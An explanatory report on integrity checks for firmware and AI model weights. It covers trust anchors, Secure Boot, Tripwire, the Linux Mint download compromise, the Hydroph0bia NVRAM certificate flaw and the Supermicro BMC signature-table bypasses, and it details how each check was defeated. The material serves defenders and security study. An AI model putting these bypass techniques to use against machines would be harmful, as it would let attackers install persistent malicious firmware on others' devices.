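# Integrity checks on firmware and AI model weights when the reference values can be altered

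## What does an integrity check compare, and what must hold for it to work?

An integrity check compares software or data with a value stored earlier, called the reference value, to detect changes. Computers make such checks when they start up, install updates and download files. The reference value may be a short summary of an approved file, a cryptographic key, or a list of many such items. The verifier is the code or device that makes the comparison and acts on the result. An attacker can defeat even a mathematically strong check by rewriting the reference value, altering the list of what the verifier examines, or making the machine skip the comparison.

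Firmware is the software stored on a device's own chips, which runs before or beneath the operating system. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that survives power-off. The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Firmware and weights are used very differently, but to a verifier both are a long string of bytes. A machine loads and acts on these bytes, and nobody can tell by looking whether a few are wrong.

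Checks on either of them share a basic form. Call the bytes x and the reference value r, and let H be a function that turns any string of bytes into a short value. The verifier computes H(x) and accepts x only if

H(x) = r

Somebody computed the reference value r earlier from a copy they had approved. An attacker can try to defeat the check by finding altered firmware or weights x that still give r, or by changing r.

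### Checksums and accidental change

The simplest choice of H is a checksum. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a checksum as a value that depends on the contents of a data object and accompanies the object, so that a later user can recompute it and compare. For example, H can be the sum of a file's bytes. A file made of the bytes 10, 20 and 30 then has the checksum 60. If a fault in a memory chip turns the 10 into 11, the sum becomes 61 and the verifier rejects the file. This check catches every error in a single byte, because changing one number in a sum changes the sum.

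An attacker can still easily change the first byte to 15. Raising it by 5 and lowering the last byte by 5 gives 15, 20, 25, which also sums to 60. The verifier therefore accepts a file that nobody approved, even though the reference value is correct and unaltered.

A check that reliably detects accidental corruption may therefore offer no protection against deliberate change. Errors from a chip fault are unrelated to the checksum, so a randomly scrambled file passes a one-byte checksum, which has 256 possible values, about one time in 256. A longer checksum makes this rarer. These odds don't apply to an attacker, who can choose a change that passes. Shirey describes an even simpler method, which is to alter the data and then alter the checksum to match. The glossary's remedy is to use a cryptographic hash and to protect the result cryptographically.

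### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash function handles the first part by computing a short, fixed-length value, called a digest, from the file. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) specifies a family of these functions with digests of 160 to 512 bits. One of them, SHA-256, produces a 32-byte digest whether the input is three bytes or a hundred gigabytes. NIST calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given digest, or to find two different messages with the same digest. Both are easy when the check uses the sum of the bytes, as the example of 15, 20, 25 showed.

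If guessing is the best method available, finding a file that matches one particular 256-bit digest takes about 2^256 tries. Finding any two files that share a digest takes only about 2^128, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones. Even this second task is infeasible, since a machine making a billion billion tries a second would need about ten trillion years. An attacker who supplies the file for approval would only need to do the second task. They could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, submit the harmless one, and later replace it with the harmful one.

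If H is SHA-256, an attacker with a changed file x′ cannot make H(x′) equal the reference value r. But H is public, so anyone can compute r′ = H(x′). An attacker who can write to the place that holds r can replace the original file x with x′ and r with r′. The verifier then computes H(x′), finds that it equals r′, and accepts the changed file. A longer digest would not help, because the attacker only has to compute one ordinary hash. For example, a digest published on the same web page as its file will catch a broken download, but whoever controls the server can replace both.

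### Authentication codes and signatures

A message authentication code (MAC) protects the result with a secret key k. It computes a tag t = MAC(k, x) from the key and the file x. Designers build MACs from hash functions or, as with the CMAC scheme in Shirey's glossary, from block ciphers such as AES. The tag can be stored beside the file in memory that anyone can write to, because an attacker who changes the file cannot compute the new tag without k.

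The verifier also needs k, so anyone who can read k out of the verifier can make a valid tag for any file. If a manufacturer puts the same k into a million laptops, someone who extracts it from one can forge tags for all the others. A MAC is better suited to a single device that checks data it stored earlier.

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps, and a matching public key, which verifiers hold. The UEFI Forum, which maintains the PC firmware standard, describes the steps in *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*. The signer hashes the message and encrypts the resulting digest with the private key to produce the signature. The verifier hashes the message again, decodes the signature with the public key, and compares the two digests. This description fits the older RSA method. Newer schemes use different arithmetic, but the keys have the same roles. On a PC, the signature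 is stored inside the program file.

The attacker must not be able to steal the private key or calculate it from the public key, which need not be secret. Yao and Brogan (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a set of draft changes to the PC firmware standard, warn that RSA with 2048-bit keys is widely used in PC firmware and is vulnerable to attack by quantum computers.

Using a signature moves the problem of a writable reference value from the digest to the public key, which the verifier now stores instead. An attacker who can overwrite that key generates a new key pair, signs x′ with the new private key, and replaces the stored public key with the new one. The verifier then accepts x′, just as it did when the attacker replaced r.

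Replacing a stored digest with a public key still leaves a value to protect from alteration, but a small value that rarely changes is much easier to protect. A digest changes with every release, so a person or process must have permission to write it. A public key can stay the same for years and can be used to verify files that do not exist yet.

| Method | Reference value | The attacker must be unable to write | The attacker must be unable to read | The attacker must be unable to forge |
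|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The stored sum | The file itself, since a matching change is easy to find | Nothing | No protection here |
| Cryptographic hash | The digest | The digest | Nothing | A different file with the same digest |
| Authentication code | The secret key | The key | The key | A valid tag without the key |
| Digital signature | The public key | The public key | The signer's private key | A valid signature without the private key |

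### Trust anchors and roots of trust

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. A verifier can take a signer's key from a certificate that arrives with the file and check that certificate with another key, so it doesn't need to store every signer's key. Shirey calls a sequence of certificates a certification path when the key in each one verifies the signature on the next. To substitute a signer's key, an attacker must either forge a certificate for the substitute or replace the key at the start of the path.

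The path starts with a key that the verifier accepts without checking it against anything else. Either no certificate covers this key, or its certificate is signed with the key itself, which proves nothing because anyone can make such a certificate. A key or digest accepted this way is a trust anchor. Shirey notes that writers use the term for a bare key, the authority that owns it, or its certificate. In each sense, the grounds for accepting it come from how it reached the verifier rather than from the mathematics. Web browsers, for example, come with a file of trust anchors that users can add to or delete from.

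A trust anchor is thus a few bytes in a file or a chip, protected only by ordinary means such as a write lock, read-only memory or a guarded room. The CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note *A vulnerability in Insyde H2O UEFI application allows for digital certificate injection* (2025) describes a case where such protection was missing. One vendor's PC firmware read a trusted certificate from an NVRAM variable, a named setting that firmware stores in memory that survives power-off. The variable was not locked, so an attacker able to write to it could insert their own certificate and then run firmware signed to match, without breaking the signature algorithm.

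The verifier is also code, so an attacker who rewrites it to approve everything can defeat the check even if the reference value is intact. A second verifier can check the first, but this chain of verifiers must also end somewhere. It ends at the root of trust, a component that the designer assumes behaves correctly and from which later checks start. This component is usually hardware or read-only code.

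Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, put this assumption into a formula. Their design for the IBM PC, called AEGIS, divides start-up into levels, from a small section of trusted code at level 0, through the rest of the firmware and the expansion cards, to the operating system. Let I_i stand for the integrity of level i, which is either true or false, and let V_i(L_{i+1}) be true if level i has successfully verified the next level up. Then, in the ideal case,

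I_0 = True

I_{i+1} = I_i AND V_i(L_{i+1})

Level 1 is sound if level 0 is sound and verified it, level 2 is sound if level 1 is sound and verified it, and so on. If one level fails its check, that level and every level above it are unsound. The soundness of level 0 has to be assumed, because no computation establishes it. Arbaugh and colleagues therefore assume an adversary who is unable or unwilling to replace the motherboard or its basic firmware. They also treat accidental and deliberate changes differently. The trusted section runs a plain checksum over itself only to catch failing memory chips, and uses hashes and signatures on everything after that. They put the added start-up time at about 0.17 seconds on a 90 MHz Pentium.

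The terms "trust anchor" and "root of trust" are easy to confuse, and sources use them inconsistently. For example, AWS's *How UEFI Secure Boot works with Amazon EC2 instances* calls a stored public key a "root of trust". In this report, that key is a trust anchor, and the root of trust is the component that reads and applies it.

A verifier must also respond when the comparison fails. Arbaugh and colleagues list three options: continue with a warning, refuse to run the component, or fetch a good copy from a trusted source. A warning still lets the bad component run. Refusal prevents that, but it lets an attacker disable the machine by corrupting one file. AEGIS therefore fetches a good copy, and *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) likewise includes recovery alongside protection and detection.

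### How Secure Boot checks a program

Secure Boot is a standard that brings the chained design to ordinary PCs. Firmware runs only the boot programs that its stored lists of keys and digests allow. The allow list is called db, and the deny list, dbx, revokes programs and signers that are no longer trusted. Microsoft has PC makers store both in the firmware's non-volatile memory at the factory. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the sequence. After the machine initialises its basic hardware, firmware begins to consult the lists as it loads further components, including drivers for storage, graphics and networking. Before running a program, firmware compares it with dbx and blocks it if there is a match. Otherwise, firmware checks db and runs the program only if db contains its digest or a certificate that verifies its signature. The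 same test applies to the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader is then responsible for continuing the checks, and it usually tests the kernel, the core of the operating system, before handing over control.

A reference value in db can therefore be either a digest, which allows one exact program, or a certificate, which allows any program its holder signs, now or later.

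### Four conditions

An integrity check can establish at most that the machine runs what somebody approved, and that approval may have been a mistake or may be out of date. Even this requires four conditions: the reference value must be authentic, the check must cover everything that matters, it must run every time, and the machine must use the same bytes that the verifier examined.

Secure Boot meets the condition of authenticity with a short chain of keys. A change to db or dbx must be signed with either a key exchange key or the platform key. A change to the list of key exchange keys must be signed with the platform key, which is the trust anchor. Anyone may read the platform key, but the UEFI Forum requires storage for it that resists both tampering and deletion. Deletion matters because firmware on a machine with no platform key is in "setup mode" and accepts changes to all the lists,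 and therefore to every reference value, without a valid signature.

Coverage also matters, because H(x) = r is evidence only about x. Microsoft's *UEFI Validation Option ROM Guidance* describes a gap in coverage involving option ROMs, which are small firmware programs on add-in hardware such as plug-in cards. Some builds of Secure Boot firmware did not check them by default, because no signed ones existed when Secure Boot was being written, and the gap was still present in a shared code base in August 2013. Such a machine could check its bootloader correctly and still run unchecked code from a card. Arbaugh and colleagues had already included expansion cards in their chain in 1996, verifying each card separately. Similarly, an AI model's weights may match their digest while someone has altered the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message.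 That prompt is part of the deployment configuration, meaning everything besides the weights that shapes a running model.

Even with a correct reference value and full coverage, a check gives no protection if it does not run or the firmware ignores the result. Designers sometimes allow this for good reasons. In the fast boot setting that the NSA describes, a PC may skip the check on programs that it uses often or that have not changed, so that it starts faster. The PC standard also has an "audit mode", in which firmware records the result of every check but starts every program regardless. This lets an owner test new lists without risking a machine that will not boot, but an attacker does not need to alter db while the mode is active. Yao and Brogan's draft would remove audit mode from the standard, though the UEFI Forum has not yet approved the change.

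The easiest condition to overlook is that the machine must run the same bytes that the verifier checked. Suppose a verifier reads a file from a disk, computes its digest and approves it, and the machine then reads the file again to run it. An attacker who controls the disk can supply x for the first reading and x′ for the second. AEGIS runs no code until the machine has verified it, except code that the designers trusted from the start. That order is right, but it does not by itself prevent this substitution. A safer verifier copies the file once into memory that the attacker cannot write to, checks that copy, and runs it. The interval between the two readings may be a fraction of a second when a PC starts, but it can be months for a weights file that an operator checks on download and loads into a server later.

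## What happens when an attacker can write the reference value?

File-integrity monitoring programs record reference values for a computer's files and later look for differences. Kim and Spafford (1993) describe an early and popular one in *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*. They wrote the program for Unix computers after repeated Internet break-ins, when administrators struggled to find every backdoor (hidden way in) that intruders had left.

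Tripwire's configuration file, its manifest, lists the files and directories to watch and which attributes of each may change without a report. An administrator first runs Tripwire on a clean machine to create the baseline, a database of each file's digests and details such as its size and owner. On later runs, perhaps once a day, Tripwire builds a new database, compares it with the baseline, and reports any file that was added, deleted or changed.

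Kim and Spafford warn that an intruder who can change the database can subvert the entire scheme. Such an intruder can overwrite one entry, which is easier than forging a file to match the stored digest. Kim and Spafford ran 130 Sun workstations for several weeks in search of a second file with the same 128-bit digest as the login program, and found none.

Choosing where to keep the database is therefore a large part of the design. A remote intruder can't alter a paper printout, but a person has to do the comparing. An ordinary file on the same disk allows automatic checks, but the intruder can edit it. Kim and Spafford recommend read-only media, such as a write-protected disk. A separate server with strictly controlled logins can serve the same purpose. Their installation procedure also moves the Tripwire program and its configuration file to read-only media. Otherwise, without touching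 the database, an intruder could replace the program with one that reports no changes, or delete a file's name from the configuration file so that it is no longer checked.

Encryption is a poor substitute for this. ATP, another integrity checker of the time, encrypted its database and added a checksum to detect tampering. Somebody had to type in the key for every run or store it on the machine, where an intruder could find it. Tripwire's database is unencrypted and open for anyone to read, because it contains nothing that helps an intruder defeat the check.

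A reference database kept on read-only media must still be updated sometimes, because files also change for good reasons. Administrators told Kim and Spafford that updating the database was among Tripwire's most important features. An intruder might substitute their own database during an update, so Tripwire's documentation suggests first putting the machine into single-user mode, which keeps everyone else off it. Tripwire can also prompt the administrator about each change in turn. Kim and Spafford advise against automating this step too far, because an administrator who approves every change without reading it may add the digest of a file the intruder altered to the database.

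The same thing happens if the administrator creates the baseline after a break-in. Linux Journal's *Intrusion Detection for the Masses* advises that an integrity checker is not worth the effort unless its database was made on a clean system.

### A checksum on the same page as the download

Many software projects publish a file's digest, usually labelled a checksum, on the page that links to the file. This gives little protection against an attacker who controls the page. On 20 February 2016, attackers broke into the website of Linux Mint, a popular free operating system, and pointed the download links for one edition at a copy containing a backdoor. They got in through the site's WordPress publishing software, according to *Trouble at Linux Mint* (Corbet, 2016). The project put the site back online without fully securing it, and the attackers restored the false link the next day.

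There is good evidence that the attackers changed the published digest too. Replying to readers beneath Linux Mint's announcement of the break-in, project leader Clement Lefebvre said the attackers had altered the links and the digests, which were made with MD5, an old hash function. The attacker, who used the name Peace, gave the same account in an interview with the news site ZDNet, quoted on a web forum by bill (2016) in *Linux Mint website hacked, ISO downloads replaced with backdoored operating system*. Anyone who downloaded the false copy while the false digest was on display, and compared the file's digest with the published one, would have seen a match.

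Lefebvre said the project learned of the attack quickly because its MD5 digests were in many places and people noticed that they contradicted each other. The attackers had changed only the website's copy of the reference value. Even so, Peace claimed control of a "few hundred" installations out of more than a thousand downloads that day, according to *Hacker Explains How He Put "Backdoor" in Hundreds of Linux Mint Downloads*.

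Several readers blamed the site's lack of HTTPS. Lefebvre replied that HTTPS would have delivered the same false information. HTTPS protects a page on its way to the reader, but the attackers had changed the page before it left the server.

Others blamed MD5, which *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* calls entirely broken. The article is right that a SHA-256 digest on the same page would have been no safer. But it overstates MD5's weakness in suggesting that an attacker could easily give a backdoored copy the same MD5 digest as the genuine one. The practical attacks on MD5 require the attacker to prepare both files, and these attackers had not prepared the genuine copy.

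The remedy for an altered reference value is a digital signature, and Linux Mint already had one when it was attacked. Its download servers held a signed list of SHA-256 digests, but the download page did not mention the list or its signature. CNCF TAG Security's *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software distribution, records that the attackers compromised the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys. The attackers therefore could not have signed a false list with the project's key.

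A new user would still have needed a genuine copy of the public key. One reader of the announcement pointed out that attackers who controlled the site could also replace the link to the key, and suggested that other community members sign the key to vouch for it. Computers already running Linux Mint verified the signature on each update using keys that had come with the system, which a break-in at the website could not change.

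### Hydroph0bia: a trusted certificate in a writable variable

H2O, the firmware that Insyde supplies to many PC makers, read a trusted certificate from an unlocked NVRAM variable. The security researcher Nikolaj Schlej discovered the flaw, CVE-2025-4275, and named it Hydroph0bia. It became public in June 2025.

Insyde's H2O firmware contains a certificate that it uses to verify certain maintenance tools and update capsules, the packages that install new firmware. Several modules may load the certificate during start-up, but the code that checks signatures is in a separate library, which the firmware calls whenever it loads a program. Insyde's developers chose to pass the certificate to that library through an NVRAM variable named SecureFlashCertData. A second variable, SecureFlashSetupMode, triggers the loading of the certificate, according to Eclypsium's *Even More Holes In Your Boot*.

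The developers meant these two variables to be volatile, so that they would disappear at each restart. Firmware would then set them again before any operating system ran, so no outsider could interfere. But the operating system can also create variables, including non-volatile ones that survive a restart, and nothing reserved these two names for firmware.

The checking code looked up the variable SecureFlashCertData by name and used whatever value was returned. In the CERT Coordination Center's note on the flaw, Schlej explains that the common library functions gave the code no way to check that the variable was volatile and set by firmware. NVD's *CVE-2025-4275 Detail* (2025), the US government's entry for the flaw, says the code failed to validate the variable's attributes, the flags that record such properties.

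An attacker with administrator rights could exploit this from the running operating system. They would create non-volatile variables with the two expected names and put their own certificate in SecureFlashCertData. They would also place a program signed with the matching private key on the EFI System Partition, the area of the disk from which firmware loads boot programs. At the next restart, the firmware would find the variables, treat the attacker's certificate as its own, correctly verify the program's signature against it, and run the program.

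Secure Boot keeps its own lists in variables that accept only signed changes, as the firmware developer 9esec explains, so storing a reference value in a variable is not necessarily a mistake. SecureFlashCertData had no such protection, yet a certificate placed there could also authorise programs to run. The attacker did not need to change db, and an owner who inspected the Secure Boot lists afterwards would have found nothing wrong with them.

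The attacker could go further and replace the firmware on Insyde machines, according to heise online's *UEFI BIOS flaws*. This follows because update capsules use the same certificate. The article also covers CVE-2025-3052, a separate flaw announced that week in which another unprotected variable let attackers switch off Secure Boot's checks.

The number of computers affected by the flaw is hard to estimate because Insyde's code reached PC makers through several layers of suppliers. Of the 20 companies the CERT Coordination Center listed in October 2025, two had confirmed they were affected, six were marked as unaffected, and the status of the other twelve, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, was unknown. In a post collected by Intruder's *CVE 2025 4275*, Schlej said owners could test a machine by searching a copy of its firmware for the text "SecureFlashCertData". If the text does not appear,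 the machine does not have the flaw.

### The fix and a simpler design

Insyde fixed the flaw in new versions of H2O, and each PC maker then had to include the fix in updates for its own models. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists 05.55.16, 05.62.16 and 05.71.16 as the first safe releases of three branches of the code. Eclypsium warned that PC makers might be slow to adopt them.

The fix leaves the certificate in NVRAM and protects the variables from the operating system. Schlej says the fix works as long as attackers cannot get around that protection, but expects that someone with physical access to the computer can still write the variables directly to the memory chip, bypassing the software that enforces the restriction.

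Schlej would have preferred a simpler design that keeps the certificates out of NVRAM. The firmware already contains them, so the checking code does not need to fetch them from somewhere the operating system can write to. Planting a variable would then no longer work, whether the attacker used software or a cable attached to the chip. The design would also avoid relying on variable locks, which the CERT Coordination Center described as poorly documented and missing from the reference code that vendors adapt.

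Keeping a value out of NVRAM is harder when its owner must be able to change it. 9esec ran into this problem in coreboot, an open-source firmware project that can run Secure Boot as an added layer. The layer checked signatures before changing db or the platform key, as the standard requires. It saved the result through SMMSTORE, a coreboot feature that writes data to the firmware's memory chip without checking what the data is. Other privileged code could call SMMSTORE directly and overwrite the same keys with no signature check.

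An attacker could even replace the platform key. A new platform key should be signed with the old one, but firmware checks this only when the key is changed. The stored key is signed only with itself, so a substitute looks as valid as the original. 9esec knew of no working attack, and noted that protections in the Linux kernel might hinder one.

9esec considered locking the store before the operating system starts, but the standard allows properly signed changes to the platform key after that point, and a lock would block them. Trusted code has to check each write instead. 9esec decided against adding that code to coreboot because there was too much of it to move and maintain, so it looked for a different design.

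### Has an administrator already won?

Both attacks require administrator rights. An administrator can already read every file on the machine, install programs and turn off antivirus software, so one could object that also being able to insert a certificate makes little difference. The 9esec article suggests that Microsoft often fixes such flaws without treating them as security issues, since it regards administrators as trusted.

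The objection is correct for some attackers. A thief with administrator rights who wants the documents now on a laptop can simply copy them and gains nothing from Hydroph0bia. An attacker without those rights must first get them to use the flaw, for instance through a separate flaw in the operating system.

The flaw is useful to an attacker who expects to lose those rights. After discovering a break-in, a company will often erase the disk and reinstall the operating system, which removes the intruder's accounts and programs. A certificate in NVRAM remains because it is stored on the motherboard. It does nothing until someone supplies a program signed to match, and a full erasure of the disk removes any such program stored there. But if the intruder has used the certificate to install altered firmware, their code survives both the erasure and replacement of the disk. TechRadar's *Most data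 centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* makes the same point about attacks through a different firmware flaw, which researchers from Anthropic and Google found in 2026.

The attacker could be a remote intruder, but could also be a repair technician, a departing employee or the seller of a used computer, who briefly has administrator rights and then hands the machine to someone else. Even if the new user reinstalls everything, the computer may still start with the attacker's code.

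An attacker also gains by running code before the operating system starts. Many companies use endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches a running computer for signs of an attack. An administrator may be able to turn EDR off, but the company may notice that the machine has stopped reporting. Such early code can avoid detection by EDR or, as the CERT Coordination Center warns, disable it by changing the low-level interfaces it depends on.

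Bootkits, malware for this early stage of start-up, already exist. The Hacker News' *11 Old Microsoft-Signed Linux UEFI Shims Could Let Attackers Bypass Secure Boot* (2026) names BlackLotus, HybridPetya and Bootkitty. These examples are better evidence of the threat than Eclypsium's statement that firmware attacks have risen dramatically, since Eclypsium sells protection against them. People have developed bootkits even though installing one generally requires already having administrator rights or physical access.

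The objection also conflicts with the design of Secure Boot, which requires changes to db to be signed even when an administrator makes them. That requirement would be pointless if administrators were meant to decide what firmware trusts, and Hydroph0bia let them bypass it.

An owner who finds that an intruder had administrator rights on an affected machine therefore has to restore the firmware as well as the operating system. The usual update program may not be enough, because altered firmware could interfere with its own replacement. It is safer to connect a separate device to the memory chip and write a clean copy. This requires physical access to the machine, which would also let an attacker get around Insyde's fix.

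## What happens when a firmware image says which of its own parts are checked?

An attacker who cannot write the reference value may still be able to change which bytes the verifier compares with it. This was possible on Supermicro servers, where a small management computer took the list of parts to check from the same file it was checking. Supermicro needed three rounds of patches, from January 2025 to January 2026, to fix this.

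That small computer is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which sits on a server's motherboard and has its own firmware. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, open a remote console and install firmware without visiting the machine. According to NSA (2023), it runs independently of the server's operating system and keeps working when the server is shut down, and attackers could use it to disable Secure Boot or change data on attached disks. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's researchers disabled Secure Boot from a BMC running another supplier's firmware, by writing directly to the server's own firmware chip and changing its NVRAM variables.

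To attack Supermicro's update check, an intruder needs administrator rights on the BMC or must trick an administrator into installing the file. Those rights can be easy to get. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that 36,872 BMCs, most of them Supermicro's, were reachable from the public internet. About two-thirds gave out data that an attacker could use to try to work out a password. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* explains that someone with administrator rights on the server itself can often reach its BMC without a separate password. An intruder who alters the BMC's firmware can keep control after the owner reinstalls the server's operating system.

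### How moved blocks keep a valid signature

*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes three steps by which the firmware running on a BMC verifies an uploaded firmware image. The BMC first reads a public key from its own flash memory and the signature from the uploaded image. It then reads a table in the image that gives the position and size of each region, such as the bootloader or the kernel. Finally, it joins the signed regions end to end, computes a single SHA-512 digest of them, and uses the public key to verify the signature against that digest.

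The public key is the trust anchor, and the uploaded file cannot change it before the check. The table listing which parts are checked is a manifest supplied by whoever made the file.

A toy image of six blocks shows why this fails. The genuine image contains a bootloader B, a table T, a kernel K and a file system F, followed by two unused blocks. The attacker wants the BMC to run an altered kernel, K′, and writes an altered table, T′, to match.

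| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 | Blocks listed in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine image | B | T | K | F | unused | unused | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Altered image | B | T′ | K′ | F | K | T | 1, 6, 5, 4 |

The attacker moves the genuine kernel and table to the unused blocks and puts the altered ones in their places. The BMC reads T′ from block 2, collects blocks 1, 6, 5 and 4 in that order, and computes

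SHA-512(B ‖ T ‖ K ‖ F)

where ‖ means joining end to end. This is exactly the digest that Supermicro signed, so the signature is valid and the BMC installs the image. At the next start, it loads its kernel from block 3, as usual, and runs K′. The attacker did not need Supermicro's private key or a second file with the same digest.

Supermicro included the table in the signed regions, as T is here. But the signature shows only that the genuine table is somewhere in the image. The verifier may have read a different one.

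The digest also doesn't record where each region was, or where one ended and the next began. An attacker can split the kernel or merge all the regions into one without changing the digest, as long as the bytes are hashed in the same order. Binarly, the firmware security company where Ivanov works, used both tricks.

Supermicro has two main versions of this check. One reads a table called fwmap, which lists all the regions and marks each as signed or unsigned. The other reads a table called sig_table, which lists only signed regions. Both had the same design error, and the flaws became public in this order:

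| Made public | Flaw in the fwmap check | Flaw in the sig_table check |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | CVE-2025-6198 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | CVE-2025-12007 |

### The first patch

Supermicro credits Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA with finding CVE-2024-10237. The fwmap table had no fixed position, so the verifier searched the image for the table's name and used the first match. An attacker could put their own table ahead of the genuine one. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) describes testing this attack on a software emulation of the BMC. The researchers put a small file system in place of the genuine file system, moved the genuine one into unused space behind it, and marked their own as unsigned. The verifier accepted the image, and the BMC ran their program at startup.

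Supermicro's patch required each table entry to start at one of several positions written into the BMC's existing firmware and allowed only certain entries to be marked "signed". The image still determined which table the verifier would find first, how long each region was, and which regions the table left out.

Binarly bypassed the patch with a table that had only one entry, a flaw now tracked as CVE-2025-7937. The entry had the permitted name "bootloader", started at a permitted position and was marked "signed". Binarly had placed the five genuine signed regions end to end from that position, and the entry covered exactly their combined length, about 45 million bytes, so the digest matched. The table no longer listed the start of the image, where the BMC's real bootloader belongs, so Binarly could put its own code there.

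### The same error behind stronger protection

Binarly found CVE-2025-6198 while examining a board that used the sig_table check. This table was always at the same position, so an attacker could not place another one ahead of it, but they could rewrite the existing table because nothing checked its entries.

Ivanov changed 512 bytes in the middle of the kernel and copied the original bytes to unused space. Ivanov then replaced the kernel's entry in the table with three entries, covering the part before the change, the copied original bytes, and the part after the change. A real board accepted the image and ran the altered kernel.

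This board appeared better protected. The verifying code ran in OP-TEE, an environment separate from the BMC's ordinary operating system, and Supermicro promised a root of trust for the BMC's firmware in its documentation. Isolation protects a verifier from alteration, but Ivanov had not altered the verifier, which correctly verified the bytes that his table listed.

### The second patches

Supermicro's September 2025 patches for the two checks relied on the same pair of tests. The table that the verifier used had to be at a fixed position, and at least one entry in it had to cover that position. If the table starts at position p, the second test looks for an entry with start s and length n such that

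s ≤ p < s + n

According to *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026), Supermicro was probably trying to prevent the use of a substitute table. But a one-byte entry starting at p satisfies the formula, which only requires that an entry cover the table's first byte.

In the fwmap check, the new patch also removed the tests added by the first, so the image could again place regions anywhere and mark any of them as signed or unsigned. Binarly put its own table at the required position and moved the genuine one to unused space, where the digest still included it. Binarly then added a one-byte unsigned entry at the required position, which passed the new test and contributed nothing to the digest. This bypass became CVE-2025-12006.

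Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes another safeguard. Before writing the new firmware to the chip, the BMC compared the table with a second list of regions and verified a checksum for each region on that list. But the second list was also in the uploaded image. Binarly shortened it so that it no longer conflicted with the altered table, and recalculated the remaining checksum.

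Bypassing the sig_table check required a slightly different method, because every entry in that table goes into the digest. Binarly split the genuine table between two entries, one covering a single byte at the required position and the other covering the remaining 4,095 bytes, which had been moved elsewhere. The substitute table only had to begin with the same byte as the genuine one. A board accepted this image as well and ran an altered kernel, whether or not the board's root-of-trust feature was switched on. This vulnerability became CVE-2025-12007.

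Binarly sells software that detects such flaws, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. But its evidence is strong, because it gave Supermicro a working image for each of these four bypasses and Supermicro confirmed them all.

### Why the January 2026 patches hold

With the latest patch to the fwmap check, the verifier requires the table it reads to be the one included in the digest. The table must be at its fixed position, and its entry for itself must give that position and the table's full size and be marked "signed". Other regions may start only at permitted positions, and the verifier also checks the size and marks of some of them.

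In the toy image, the table must now be in block 2, and the digest must include all of block 2. If the attacker puts T′ there, the digest changes and no longer matches the signature. If the attacker leaves T there, the verifier follows the genuine list to block 3, finds K′, and again computes the wrong digest.

The sig_table check now allows entries to start only at the beginning of the image or near its end, where the signature is stored. An entry that starts at the beginning covers an unbroken run of bytes. An attacker can no longer skip a changed part of the kernel and supply the original bytes from somewhere else.

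In both checks, the existing firmware now sets the permitted layout, which the uploaded image could previously rearrange. At least one Supermicro board, the X12STL-F, already had the list of regions written into its verifier's code, and Binarly found that CVE-2024-10237 did not affect it.

Ivanov examined the patched firmware for two boards, one for each version of the check, and concludes that the new tests block every attack based on moving regions. Supermicro lists more than a hundred affected models, including the H13DSG-OM, which its *Security Center* associates with AMD's MI300X AI accelerators. The company said it knew of no malicious use of the flaws. It also warned that some boards need an intermediate firmware version before the fix can be installed.

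### What the patches left undone

Supermicro did not replace its signing keys, so older releases with the flawed checks still have valid signatures. Only the new layout rules stop an attacker from reinstalling them. Those rules reject the old releases because their kernel is at a position that is no longer permitted. Ivanov recommends changing the keys as well. The present protection is partly a side effect of where the regions are, and a future layout change could remove it.

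Ivanov also could not see why Supermicro put the new sig_table tests in a library that runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, rather than in OP-TEE, where the earlier tests ran. Someone with root access to that operating system might be able to bypass the new tests.

As with Hydroph0bia, a bypass would let an intruder install firmware that remains after they lose those rights. Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) lists a later flaw that could let an authorised attacker run their own code on Supermicro BMCs. Running code is often a step towards root access, though it does not necessarily provide it.

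The third weakness arises after an update. In September 2025, Ivanov found that the sig_table board authenticated only its bootloader at start-up, not the kernel. An altered kernel that got past the update check once could therefore run at every later start. Binarly had earlier reported that the start-up check used test keys for some parts of the image. Supermicro replied that other code authenticated the image with its production keys. Ivanov answered that the flaw in the update check showed that any step can fail, so every step has to be secure.

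An administrator can avoid the table problem by comparing a digest of the entire downloaded file with the one on Supermicro's website, as Binarly advises. That digest covers every byte, so moving blocks around changes it. This check helps an administrator who receives a false update, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has administrator rights and uploads the file themselves.

### Coverage is a reference value

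The basic check, H(x) = r, does not specify how the verifier chooses x. Let I be the whole image, let C be the list of regions to check, and let I[C] be the bytes that C selects, joined in order. The verifier accepts the image if

H(I[C]) = r

In Supermicro's design, a signature protected the reference value r, but the attacker supplied both the firmware image I and C, which selected the parts of I to check. The attacker could keep a copy of the signed bytes somewhere in I, write a C that selected that copy, and then change everything else in I.

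The list of what a check covers is itself a reference value, so it needs the same protection as the digest or key. Kim and Spafford followed this rule when they told administrators to keep Tripwire's configuration file on read-only media. The rule also applies to a signature on a folder of AI model files if an attacker can choose which files the signature leaves out.

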